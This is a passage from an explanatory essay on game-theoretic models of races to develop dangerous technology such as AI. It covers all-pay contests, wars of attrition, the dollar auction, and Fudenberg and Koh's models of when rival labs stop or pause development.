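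| Number of players | Catastrophe when α = 3 | Catastrophe when α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

Even in the least dangerous equilibria, then, players who fear a catastrophe far more than they want to win may accept a 42 percent chance of one. There is always another equilibrium, in which everyone drops all restrictions because one player's restraint is useless when the others show none. Polborn argues that the players could avoid this equilibrium if they moved in turn.

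In this model, the race is most dangerous with two players, and each additional player makes it safer. A year later, in the paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, Polborn found that more firms make the race more dangerous. The results are compatible because the models differ in when a player causes harm. In the 2025 model, a player that goes further than the others endangers everyone whether or not it wins. Additional rivals reduce the benefit of going further, since one small step is less likely to beat all of them, but they hardly reduce the expected harm. In Game C, a firm's carelessness does harm only if the firm wins, so additional rivals reduce the expected harm as well.

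Game B lies between the two, because each firm becomes more careful as rivals join, but each new firm also adds a separate risk. Polborn's players add no separate risks, because they all face the same threshold. If ten labs train similar systems by similar methods, one shared threshold may be a fair description. If their failures are more likely to come from their own mistakes, separate risks fit better, and the reassuring result about large numbers no longer holds.

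### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Gan tries to measure how much of the danger comes from each of the two motives for cutting corners, the contest and the shared harm. In his model, labs choose what share of their computing power goes to capability research, while safety research stays at 5 percent and customers get the rest. A lab's chance of winning depends on its arrival date, not its spending. Each month of head start over a rival multiplies the lab's chance of winning, relative to that rival's, by e^κ, where κ is the sensitivity of the contest. In his main scenario κ is 0.075 a month, so a lab that arrives a year before both of its rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with one third when all three arrive together.

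Gan asks how much safety a lab would have to gain before it accepted another month of delay. He measures the gain as a reduction in cumulative hazard, the total of the monthly hazard rates over the dangerous period. Let r be the monthly discount rate, N the number of labs and π the prize's share of what the whole industry will be worth. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, the required gain is only r, because delay costs the industry time and the prize still goes to one of them. For a racing lab it is

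Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The first term is N times as large as under the common rule because the lab counts only 1/N of the danger its own work creates. The second term comes from the contest for the prize. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and a prize worth half the total, the first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent, so the required gain is about 8.3 percent a month.

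| What motivates the labs | Gain required for a month's delay | Computing power used for research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and shared harm | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only: each lab counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Shared harm only: speed does not affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
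| Neither: a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing adds 69 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If Gan removes the contest first, it seems to account for 91 percent of this increase. If he removes shared harm first, removing the contest afterwards eliminates only the remaining 39 percent. The results differ because the two motives reinforce each other, so removing either one also weakens the other. Gan reports the average of the two results, 65 percent. This is a reasonable convention, but no fact about the labs makes it the true share.

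All these figures depend on the calibration. Gan took the 18 months, the three companies and the 75 percent chance of disaster from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The estimate that strict safety rules would cut that chance to 40 percent comes from the same example. He assumed that computing power doubles every six months and that racing labs devote half of it to research, then chose the value of κ that makes that split an equilibrium.

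Gan's calculation therefore attributes to the contest any speed that the other motives in the model cannot explain. Labs might also race because they think the danger is much lower than 75 percent, because they earn money from better models along the way, or because they fear a foreign rival. The model includes none of these reasons, so a real lab that acted on them would appear in the calculation to care intensely about the prize.

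The assumed level of danger matters most. If the chance of disaster at full speed is 25 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the excess when Gan removes it first and 20 percent when he removes it second. The average falls to 44 percent, which makes shared harm the larger motive. If the chance is below about 12 percent, the calibration fails, because impatience and shared harm alone would push labs past the assumed research share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not specific to a race at full speed, for which the figure should be higher, but they are a reason to treat the 91 percent as a high-end estimate.

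Other assumptions affect the shares less. Doubling the length of the dangerous period at full speed to 36 months raises the average from 65 to 69 percent. The risks are more sensitive than the shares. Halving κ lowers the racing labs' research share from 50 to 8 percent and the chance of disaster from 75 to 49 percent. If the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ fits the assumed behaviour. The common rule is also extreme, since it nearly stops research, leaving it 0.06 percent of the labs' computing power. If the rule could delay the end of the period by no more than a year, it could reduce the chance of disaster to 47 percent at best.

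The finding that both motives matter is more reliable than the estimate of how much each one matters, and it is enough to show why some remedies fall short. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers safety controls and outside audits but does not limit speed. Gan calculates that if such audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, offsetting part of the benefit.

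Restraint by a single lab also has less effect in his model than in Game C. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of disaster falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would bring if it bound all three. If the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps, a modest slowdown by one lab instead makes the others speed up.

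Gan's most unexpected remedy is complete openness. If every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's work would also move all the labs forward together, so the lab would weigh all of the added danger against all of the added speed. Labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone enforcing it. But publication would have to be immediate and complete, since a lab that published six months late would keep a six-month lead. Foreign competitors, which the model omits, could also read the findings.

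## How long players hold out in a war of attrition

In a war of attrition, a firm chooses when to give up, rather than how hard to try as in an all-pay auction or a lottery contest. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each lose c a month for as long as both stay in. When one quits, the other takes a prize worth v and the losses stop. If Alder plans to quit after a months and Birch after b months, and a is larger, Alder ends up with v − cb and Birch with −cb. If a and b are equal, a coin toss decides who gets the prize.

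*An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction* (Krishna and Morgan, 1997) compares this with an ordinary second-price auction, in which the winner also pays the runner-up's bid but the loser pays nothing.

The rule makes sense only if Alder can see Birch leave. Otherwise Alder would have to carry out its whole plan, and the game would be an all-pay auction. A research race can be either kind. A government that cannot tell whether a rival has closed its secret weapons programme may keep funding its own programme long after the rival has quit.

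### Quitting at a steady rate

Suppose first that the two firms are identical and follow the same strategy. They cannot both plan to quit in month 6, because either could win by staying a moment longer. They have to randomise when they quit, which they will do only if the expected gain from staying a little longer equals the cost.

Staying for another short time dt costs Alder c · dt. If Birch quits at a hazard rate h, Alder wins the prize during that time with probability h · dt. The gain and the cost balance when

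h · v = c, so h = c / v

When the prize v is worth 10 and the monthly cost c of staying in is 1, each firm quits at a rate of 10 percent a month. The contest ends when either firm quits, so it ends at a rate of 20 percent a month and lasts 1/0.2 = 5 months on average. Each firm pays 5 on average, so their average combined spending equals the value of the prize, as it does for two equal firms in an all-pay auction.

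The amounts firms spend vary much more than in an all-pay auction, where no firm ever bids more than the prize is worth. Half of these contests end within three and a half months. But 37 percent last more than 5 months, when the firms' combined spending exceeds the value of the prize, and 14 percent last more than 10, when even the winner loses money. A firm still fighting in month 12 is acting rationally, because it can't recover its earlier payments and faces the same choice as in month 1, which is whether to pay 1 for a 10 percent chance of winning 10.

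A lower monthly cost of fighting, c, does not reduce the firms' average total spending, because the contest lasts longer. If c falls to 0.5, each firm quits at a rate of 5 percent a month, the contest lasts 10 months on average, and total spending still averages 10.

*The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) solves a general version in which costs and prizes change over time. At each moment, a player quits at a rate equal to its rival's cost of waiting divided by what the rival would gain if the player quit. If the cost of waiting rises, for example because the risk of a disaster is growing, the players quit at a higher rate.

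### Equilibria in which one player quits at once

The same two firms could also avoid fighting. Suppose Alder plans never to quit and Birch plans to quit immediately. Birch cannot gain by staying, because it would pay every month and never win. Alder gets the prize without paying, so it has no reason to change its plan either. These plans form an equilibrium, and so do the same plans with the roles reversed.

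There are many equilibria between these extremes. Suppose Alder quits at the start with probability 40 percent and, if it stays, both firms quit at a rate of 10 percent a month as before. Birch then expects to gain 4, Alder expects to gain nothing, and total spending averages 6. Only one firm can have a chance of quitting at the start, because if both did, each would do better to wait an instant and see whether the other had quit. Depending on the equilibrium, average total spending can be anything from zero to the full value of the prize.

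Game theorists often discard equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. Alder's threat to fight forever is credible. If Birch fails to quit on time, Alder still expects it to quit a moment later, so it is worth staying a moment longer. The same is true at every later moment. Hendricks and colleagues found that in any interesting application, at least one equilibrium with immediate quitting rests only on credible threats. The mixed equilibria do too.

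Theory therefore gives no reason to expect a long fight rather than an immediate surrender, or to expect Alder to surrender rather than Birch. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019) point out in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* that most research has concentrated on the mixed equilibrium. They argue that the attrition disappears if the players' gains and losses while fighting vary at random and the two would get different amounts by quitting.

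### The keener player quits sooner

A stranger problem with the mixed equilibrium is that, when the firms value the prize differently, the one that values it more quits at a higher rate. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to Alder and 6 to Birch, and staying costs each of them 1 a month. Birch is willing to randomise only if Alder quits at a rate of 1/6 a month, and Alder is willing to randomise only if Birch quits at a rate of 1/10 a month. Alder therefore wins only 37.5 percent of the time, and its average gain after costs is zero. In the all-pay auction with the same values, Alder won 70 percent of the time and gained 4 on average.

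If the prize becomes worth 20 to Alder, Alder quits at the same rate as before, because that rate depends on Birch's value. Birch now quits at only 5 percent a month, so Alder's chance of winning falls to 23 percent. Alder loses more often because it has more to gain, which few people would expect. In *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, Myatt (2005) calls this equilibrium "quirky". Myatt notes that Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson found the result troubling in 1989 and suggested that the weaker player should concede at once.

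One way to get that answer is to let the firms pay in large amounts. Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2006), in *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition*, studied two bidders with unlimited budgets who take turns to raise their bids. If each can raise its bid only by the smallest unit at a time, all the equilibria above remain. If they can raise their bids by any amount, the bidder with the higher value always wins. It never has to make a large jump, because its rival foresees a jump too big to be worth matching and gives up.

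A deadline can have the same effect. Suppose a coin toss awards the prize if both firms are still in after 12 months. From month 7 onward, Alder would rather wait for the toss than quit, because waiting costs at most 5 and half the prize is worth 5. Birch would not prefer waiting for the toss until month 9. If the contest reached month 7, Birch would know that Alder was going to stay, and would quit. Expecting this, Alder would not quit shortly before month 7, so Birch would quit earlier still. The same argument applies at each earlier point back to the start, so Birch quits at once.

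### A small chance that a rival never quits

Economists usually select an equilibrium by assuming that each player has a small chance of being unable or unwilling to quit. They call such a player an obstinate or never-quitting type. For example, each firm might have a 1 percent chance of being this type, with neither knowing whether its rival is.

An ordinary firm must still be indifferent between staying and quitting. Birch must therefore expect Alder to quit at a rate of 1/6 a month, and Alder must expect Birch to quit at a rate of 1/10 a month. Both rates allow for the chance that the other firm is obstinate. The longer Alder stays, the more likely it is to be obstinate. The chance that Alder has not quit after t months is e^(−t/6), which falls to 1 percent after about 27.6 months. An ordinary Alder would have quit by then, so Birch can be certain that Alder is obstinate. Alder would need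 46 months to be certain of the same about Birch, because Birch quits at a lower rate.

But an ordinary firm quits as soon as it is sure that its rival never will. Both firms must therefore become certain at the same moment, and that is possible only if Birch has some chance q of quitting at the very start:

(1 − q) · e^(−27.6/10) = 0.01, so q = 0.84

The rarer the obstinate types, the more certain it is that Birch quits immediately:

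| Chance that each firm never quits | Chance that Birch quits at the start |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 1% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 94% |
| One in a million | 99.6% |

Dekel and colleagues describe the same limit, in which the player with the higher value, here Alder, wins immediately. The ordinary Alder's readiness to give up quickly, which made it lose before, now makes it win, because Birch soon has to conclude that an Alder still in the contest is not ordinary.

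The selection depends on both how likely each firm is to be obstinate and how much it wants the prize. If Birch has a 10 percent chance of never quitting and Alder only a 0.1 percent chance, Alder quits at the start 95 percent of the time, even though Alder values the prize more. If the firms are equal in both respects, neither has a reason to quit at the start, and they fight as they do in the symmetric equilibrium. This method therefore does not rule out long contests between equals.

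A firm might have good reason never to quit, although some theorists object that a player who fights forever isn't rational and that game theory should explain what rational players do. Myatt cites a 1986 model by Fudenberg and Tirole of firms leaving a shrinking industry, in which a firm may be so efficient that it stays profitable even with a competitor. Its rival can't be sure that it isn't facing such a firm.

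### When firms hide what the prize is worth

With private information, the firms also no longer need to randomise. In the earlier example, each firm's private value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Staying costs 1 per unit of time, and both firms follow the same rule b, under which a firm with a higher value stays longer.

Consider a firm with value v when every rival with a lower value would already have quit. The rival's value must then be somewhere between v and 1. If the firm stays until rivals with values up to v + dv have gone, it wins v with probability dv/(1 − v), and it pays b′(v) · dv for the extra time. The two balance when b′(v) = v/(1 − v), which gives

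b(v) = −ln(1 − v) − v

Krishna and Morgan's general formula reduces to this in the uniform case. In the all-pay auction, the same firm would bid v²/2.

| Value of the prize to the firm | Most it will pay in a war of attrition | Its bid in an all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 3.62 | 0.49 |

A firm that values the prize at 0.99 is prepared to spend more than three times that amount to win it. It rarely has to, because it stops paying when its rival quits, and most rivals quit early. As a firm's value approaches 1, the time it plans to hold out grows without limit, whereas bids in the all-pay auction never exceed 0.5. Even so, each firm spends 1/6 on average in either game, and the firm with the higher value always wins.

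That equality depends on the firms' values being independent. Firms racing for the same market probably see much of the same evidence about its size, so if one is optimistic, the other is likely to be too. Krishna and Morgan call such information *affiliated*, and show that players then spend at least as much in a war of attrition as in an all-pay auction. In both games, if Alder has good news, Birch is more likely to have it too and be harder to beat. In a war of attrition, Alder can also expect to pay more if it wins, because an optimistic Birch takes longer to quit. In one of their examples, competition removes all of the players' expected profit, even though each has private information.

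The result holds only if the link between the firms' information is not too strong. Krishna and Morgan quote an example from Robert Weber in which two bidders receive signals that are either both between 0 and 1 or both between 1 and 2. A bidder with a signal of 0.99 is almost certainly ahead and bids high, while one with 1.01 is almost certainly behind and bids nearly zero, so better news no longer means greater persistence.

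Amann and Leininger proved that when values are private, the war of attrition has infinitely many equilibria, whereas the all-pay auction has only one. Private information therefore does not determine which equilibrium the players in a war of attrition will choose. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) found that any visible difference between two animals can support very unequal behaviour, even if it doesn't affect what they stand to win or lose. For example, the animal that arrived first might always fight while the latecomer always retreats.

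Myatt combined private values with a small chance that a player fails to quit. This leaves a single equilibrium, in which the player that others believe to be weaker almost always quits at once, whatever its true value. Who quits may therefore have little to do with who is actually stronger. Suppose Alder's and Birch's values follow exponential distributions with averages of 10 and 9. Birch has the higher value 47 percent of the time, but as the chance of a failure to quit shrinks towards zero, Birch quits at the start in nearly every contest.

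If perceived strength decides the contest, a firm may do better to look committed than to improve its product. The beliefs that matter most are about whether a player values the prize very highly. *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition* (Myatt, 2025) reports that greater uncertainty about a player therefore tends to make it stronger, since a poorly understood firm might value the prize enormously. Myatt also concludes that the war of attrition cannot by itself explain why strikes and other standoffs last so long. He acknowledges, however, that an instant exit requires the chance of failing to quit to be extremely small, and that players who seem nearly equal may still fight.

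### How a crowded field thins out

*The Generalized War of Attrition* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1999) studies firms with private values competing for a fixed number of prizes. If firms stop paying when they quit, enough of them quit immediately to leave only one more firm than there are prizes. When ten firms compete for one prize, the eight with the lowest values quit at once, even though each firm knows only its own value.

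Suppose three firms remain and Cedar, the weakest, is about to quit. If Cedar waited a little longer and another firm happened to leave, Cedar would be the weaker of the remaining two and would quit straight away without the prize. Waiting would cost Cedar money and gain it nothing, so it quits immediately. Paying to wait is worthwhile only when two firms are left, because one more exit then gives the remaining firm the prize.

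The result changes if firms keep paying after they give up. In Klemperer and Bulow's example, an industry has to agree on a technical standard, and every firm loses money until the industry settles on one, even if the firm has abandoned its own design. Quitting then doesn't directly save a firm any money, and each firm's exit time depends neither on how many rivals there are nor on what they do. A long contest among many firms is therefore hard to explain as a simple fight for one prize. Either several firms can win, or they lose little by staying, or quitting would not end their losses.

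### Escalation with limited budgets

Governments in an arms race, like bidders in a dollar auction, spend resources that they won't get back. O'Neill (1986) made this comparison in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* and solved Shubik's dollar auction for two players with limited money. They bid in units of five cents, and a player who would gain nothing by bidding stays silent. When each has $2.50, the first player should bid 60 cents and the second should not bid.

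Backward induction, which means reasoning from the end of the game to the beginning, explains the odd figure. A bid of $2.50 wins, because the rival has no more money. A player who has bid $1.55 can raise it to $2.50 for another 95 cents, which is worth paying for a dollar, and so will do it if challenged. A rival with a lower bid would have to spend at least a dollar more to prevent this, so a bid of $1.55 effectively wins. By the same reasoning, a player at 60 cents would pay another 95 cents to reach $1.55, so a bid of 60 cents effectively wins too. The first player bids 60 cents and gains 40 cents. The second player doesn't bid, because an effective reply would take $1.55, which is more than the prize is worth.

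The solution is precise, but a small change in the players' budgets can change it greatly. If both players had $1.95, the first could win by bidding 5 cents, but with $1.90 each, the first would have to open with 95 cents.

Dekel and colleagues show that when the budgets differ and the players can raise their bids only a little at a time, the player with the larger budget wins immediately. Suppose Alder could afford 90 months of fighting and Birch 100. In month 90, Birch would pay for one more month to get the prize, so Alder cannot win by staying that long. Paying for month 89 is therefore pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so Alder quits at the start. Birch wins without having to spend its budget, even if Alder values the prize far more and neither side would ever choose to spend close to its limit.

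O'Neill concluded that the dollar auction is "not innately a trap", unlike the prisoner's dilemma, because rational players would not bid against each other. If so, escalation must come from a mistake. But his argument works only if both players know both budgets exactly and trust each other to follow a long chain of reasoning. Governments rarely know how much a rival could spend, and they can borrow. He also ruled out threats and collusion, which are a large part of how states deal with each other.

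Without a budget limit, players have no last step from which to reason backward. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2009) shows that it is not an equilibrium for both players never to bid, since either could take the prize with a single bid. Rational players with limited budgets may also escalate. *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* (Waniek, Nieścieruk et al., 2015) reports that Leininger found mixed equilibria with escalation in 1989, and that Demange showed in 1992 that escalation may be the only stable outcome when the players' strength is uncertain.

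In experiments, people often bid well past a dollar. Few of them work backwards from $2.50 to 60 cents, and at every step they are tempted to add one more small bid. Waniek and colleagues suggest spite as another reason. In their model, a player who enjoys the opponent's losses faces someone following O'Neill's strategy. When budgets are equal, a strongly spiteful player can nearly always make the opponent spend most of their money and still win the dollar. A player who cares only about the opponent's losses can do more damage with a smaller budget than with a larger one, because a weak challenger is easier to underestimate.

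### When staying in becomes dangerous

So far, none of this bears on safety. In the basic game, players lose money until they quit. Two delivery firms that sell below cost until one collapses may ruin their investors, but their customers benefit more the longer the fight lasts.

But the length of the contest matters in itself if staying in requires something dangerous, such as experiments that each firm must keep running to remain a contender. If investors halve each firm's monthly losses, total spending in the symmetric equilibrium stays the same, but everyone is exposed to the danger for twice as long. Two identical pairs of firms could also create very different amounts of danger, because one pair may fight for months while a firm in the other pair gives up on the first day. As in Game B, a firm that drops out may still be exposed to its rival's experiments.

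## When rivals stop developing a dangerous technology

A firm that stops developing a dangerous technology remains in danger as long as a rival continues. Fudenberg and Koh model this problem in *Racing to Ruin*. Two firms advance their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate depends only on the leader's technology, so a trailing firm does not add to the danger. Once both have stopped, the danger is over, and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

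These assumptions fit a technology with an unknown breaking point. Firms that have stopped without a disaster know that they have not reached it, and using the technology they already have is safe.

### How far the firms go

Suppose Birch has already stopped, and Alder is deciding whether to continue a little longer. Continuing raises all of Alder's future profits by some percentage but risks destroying them. Alder should continue as long as the growth rate of its profits exceeds the hazard rate. For example, it should continue for another month if doing so would raise profits by 5 percent and carry a 3 percent chance of disaster.

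The size of the profits does not affect this decision, because profits ten times as large would give Alder ten times as much to gain and ten times as much to lose. In an all-pay auction between equals, by contrast, a larger prize always leads to more effort. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where better technology lowers manufacturing costs, a larger market even makes the firms stop earlier, because cutting costs then adds proportionally less to their profits.

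If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the rule sets two limits on how far the leader can get in equilibrium. The *ceiling* is the point at which a firm level with its rival would stop if it expected the rival to go no further. The *floor* is the point at which a monopolist would stop, meaning a firm whose rival never advanced beyond its starting point.

The firms never pass the ceiling. Suppose both reach it and Alder stops. Birch sees that its rival has stopped, so by the definition of the ceiling it stops too. Alder can therefore end the race by stopping. If Alder continued, its best outcome would be for Birch to stay where it was, and even then continuing would be worse than stopping, so Alder stops. The argument also works with more than two firms, since each knows that the others will see it stop and respond.

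The leader gets at least as far as the floor, the point where a monopolist would stop. One firm has to stop last, and its rival is then level or behind. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never weakens a firm's incentive to progress, so the last firm to stop reaches at least the floor. The leader could fall short only if both firms stopped at the same moment, but then either would gain by continuing alone.

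Within these limits, the firms either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different times below it. A firm may want to stop early because its rival, facing a weaker competitor, then has less reason to continue and stops sooner. In an August 2026 revision, Fudenberg and Koh show that the firms stop together at the ceiling in every equilibrium if and only if doing so gives a firm a higher payoff than stopping first at any earlier date.

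### What rivalry adds

Suppose that a firm's technology level, x, is the number of years it has spent developing. It earns a share of a prize worth e^(0.3x) a year, and if Alder is at x and Birch at y, Alder's share is

e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy))

The *share sensitivity* γ is how strongly a technical lead attracts customers. When the leader is at level t, the hazard rate is 0.2e^(0.4t) a year.

When the firms are level, further progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.3 + γ/2. The 0.3 is growth in the prize, and γ/2 comes from taking customers from the rival. At the ceiling, this rate equals the hazard, so

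t = ln((0.3 + γ/2) / 0.2) / 0.4

| Share sensitivity (γ) | Market share of a firm one year ahead | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster by the floor | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 22% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.95 | 2.53 | 45% | 58% |
| 1 | 73% | 1.91 | 3.47 | 44% | 78% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.60 | 4.68 | 36% | 94% |

As rivalry increases, the ceiling rises because a small lead becomes worth more. The floor eventually falls, because a firm whose rival is stuck at the start soon has nearly the whole market and little left to gain.

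If the firms could bind themselves to a common stopping date, their joint optimum would be to stop at 1.01, whatever the share sensitivity. Neither would take customers from the other, so they would weigh only the growth of 0.3 against the hazard. With no rivalry, they stop at that date without an agreement, even though neither cares about the harm to the other. Shared danger alone doesn't make these firms stop too late. It does in Gan's model, because there each lab's research adds its own hazard.

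With a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the firms stop together at the ceiling if the share sensitivity is below about 1.8. The next table uses a share sensitivity of 1 and scales profits so that each firm's expected future profits would be worth 100 if neither firm ever started.

| What the firms do | Level at which the leader stops | Chance of disaster | Alder's profits | Birch's profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
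| Neither starts | 0 | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| Joint optimum | 1.01 | 22% | 105 | 105 |
| Equilibrium | 3.47 | 78% | 73 | 73 |
| Alder never starts, and Birch responds | 1.91 | 44% | 21 | 169 |

In equilibrium, both firms expect to do worse than if the technology had never been developed beyond its starting point. Even at the joint optimum, they accept a 22 percent chance of disaster to raise their expected profits by 5 percent. If a disaster also harmed outsiders, society would probably want the firms not to start at all.

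In the last row, Alder restrains itself unilaterally by never starting. This makes Birch stop much earlier and cuts the danger almost in half, but Alder loses most of its profits. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, restraint can benefit a firm in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, because a slower firm also becomes safer if it wins. Alder gets no such benefit here, because it can only yield to Birch.

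### From a dilemma to a coordination problem

In the example with a share sensitivity of 1, both firms want the race to continue while the hazard is below 0.3 a year. Between 0.3 and 0.8, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both would gain if they stopped together, but each would continue even if it knew that the other had stopped.

When the danger is above 0.8, a firm whose rival has stopped will want to stop too, out of self-interest, because the danger outweighs the value of the customers it could take. But neither firm wants to stop alone. If Alder stopped while Birch continued, Birch would take Alder's customers and the danger would continue. The firms now face a coordination problem, since each wants to stop only if the other does.

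When each firm can see the other stop, they solve the coordination problem as soon as it arises. But the dilemma that comes before it remains, so they stop only when that dilemma ends, at 3.47. Good information alone therefore cannot get them to stop at their joint optimum of 1.01. If stopping is irreversible, stopping there would require an enforceable agreement.

### When a stop takes time to notice

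The argument for the ceiling depends on Birch seeing Alder stop. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the news reaches Birch after a random delay, at a rate of ω a year, so the average delay is 1/ω years. Birch keeps developing until the news arrives.

They use a simpler market to isolate the effect of the delay. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β, the hazard is a constant λ, and the discount rate is r. In their example, α is 0.5, β is 0.25, λ is 1 and r is 0.1. Since the hazard exceeds α from the start, firms that could see each other stop would both stop immediately.

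The firms' choices have the following values, measured in years of a firm's current profit:

Both stop: 1 / r = 10

Both race forever: 1 / (r + λ − α + β) = 1.18

Alder stops first: (1 + ω/r) / (r + λ + β + ω)

If both race, profits grow at α − β, but discounting and the hazard reduce their value. If Alder stops first, its profits shrink at the rate β while Birch pulls ahead, and the hazard remains. At the rate ω, Birch learns the news and stops too, after which Alder keeps its remaining profits safely. Stopping first is worth the same as racing forever when

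ω = rα / (λ − α + β) = 0.05 / 0.75 = 1/15

If detection is slower than this, a firm cannot gain by stopping while its rival races, so racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium. Both firms stopping at once is an equilibrium too.

A detection rate of 1/15 means an average lag of 15 years, in an example where racing leads to disaster after one year on average. Even monitoring this poor is enough because safety is worth so much more than racing that a small chance of a response justifies stopping first. The lag must be shorter when the danger is closer to the profit from racing. With a hazard of 0.55 and a discount rate of 0.3, for example, it would have to average less than 2 years. In general, firms need faster detection when progress is more profitable or they are less patient, and can manage with slower detection when the technology is more dangerous.

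If detection is fast enough, the race ends in every equilibrium, but not immediately. Each firm would rather stop second, because it can then keep advancing until it learns that its rival has stopped. This makes the game a war of attrition in which the prize is the progress a firm makes during the detection lag.

Faster detection shrinks that prize. Stopping second is worth 0.63 years of current profit more than stopping first when the average lag is a tenth of a year, but only 0.07 years more when it is a hundredth. In both cases, delay costs each firm about 7.5 years of current profit for every year that both continue, so a firm will not delay for long to win the smaller prize. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the average lag. Their proof requires that a rival's progress keeps hurting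 a firm at advanced levels of technology, and that the hazard does not grow without limit.

### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that the other is rational. Now suppose that each might be a type that never stops. In the ordinary war of attrition, a firm that was sure it faced such a rival would leave. Here, leaving lets the rival take the market and doesn't end the danger, so a firm that expects its rival to race forever races too.

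The firms could both stop on an agreed date, or one could stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster detection affects these plans differently.

When two firms agree to stop on a set date, each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If detection takes years, waiting is risky, because a firm whose rival has already stopped prolongs the danger until it finds out. If detection takes only months, waiting adds less danger, so each firm prefers to check first, and if both wait for proof, neither stops. Faster detection does help a firm that stops first, because a rational rival responds sooner.

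Suppose the profit figures are the same as before and each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. Stopping is worthwhile only if the expected gain from a rational rival exceeds the expected cost of stopping when the rival never will. That expected cost is 0.40 years of current profit, however fast detection is.

| Average detection lag | Expected gain from stopping at the agreed date instead of waiting for proof | Expected gain from stopping first | Result |
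|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.49 | 0.08 | Stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 1 year | 0.26 | 0.29 | Every equilibrium is a race to disaster |
| 6 months | 0.16 | 0.42 | Stopping first pays, so rational firms cannot be certain to race forever |

Better monitoring first ends restraint and then restores it in a different form. Fudenberg and Koh put the first change at a detection rate of 0.43 per year, an average lag of about 2.3 years, and the second at 1.79 per year, an average lag of about 6.7 months.

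Restraint is still fragile after it returns. At this level of trust, their result puts an upper bound of about 30 percent on the chance that two rational firms race forever, even with instant detection. The bound falls quickly as trust rises. If each firm thinks its rival is as likely to be rational as not, the bound is below 1 percent even with a lag of 6.7 months.

In this example, faster detection does harm only when a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7 and 12 percent. Few executives are likely to be that pessimistic about each other, though some governments might be. The thresholds are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so they would probably be higher for a less dangerous technology. The August revision replaces "trust" with "perceived rationality", which is more accurate because a firm in the model doubts only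 whether its rival would stop if stopping were in the rival's own interest, not whether the rival is honest or well-meaning.

### Danger that outlasts the race

A technology may stay dangerous after its developers stop. For example, criminals might misuse an AI system that is already on sale. Fudenberg and Koh show that the stopping rule then changes. A firm has to live with the existing danger whether or not it stops, so it counts only the danger that further progress would add. If λ(t) is the hazard at level t and λ′(t) is how fast the hazard rises, a firm level with its rival stops when its profit growth is no more than

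λ′(t) / (r + λ(t))

A severe but constant hazard no longer restrains anyone, because the numerator of this fraction is zero. In the market-share example, the fraction always stays below 0.4, while the profits of firms at the same level grow at 0.8 when share sensitivity is 1, so there is no ceiling. Without rivalry, the firms would still stop at 1.01. Raising the hazard equally at every level would now prolong the race, because firms that are likely to lose everything anyway have less to protect.

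Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that if each firm near the frontier added its own danger, a firm that stopped first might encourage its rival to race for longer, because racing alone would be safer.

### Pausing while safety catches up

A real lab that pauses can usually start again, as OpenAI did in August 2026. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for this by letting firms choose any speed from 0 to 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or how well institutions have prepared, advances at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a hazard that stays the same or rises as the leader gets further ahead of the threshold, and the hazard continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

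Fudenberg and Koh compare two kinds of behaviour. When firms *race*, both always go at full speed. When they *pace*, firms that are level at the safety threshold advance with it at speed g. If one firm is behind, it goes at full speed to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. The leader's willingness to wait makes pacing possible, because a firm that slows down does not risk losing its place permanently. But a leader that is too far beyond the safety threshold keeps going at full speed, because waiting would take too long.

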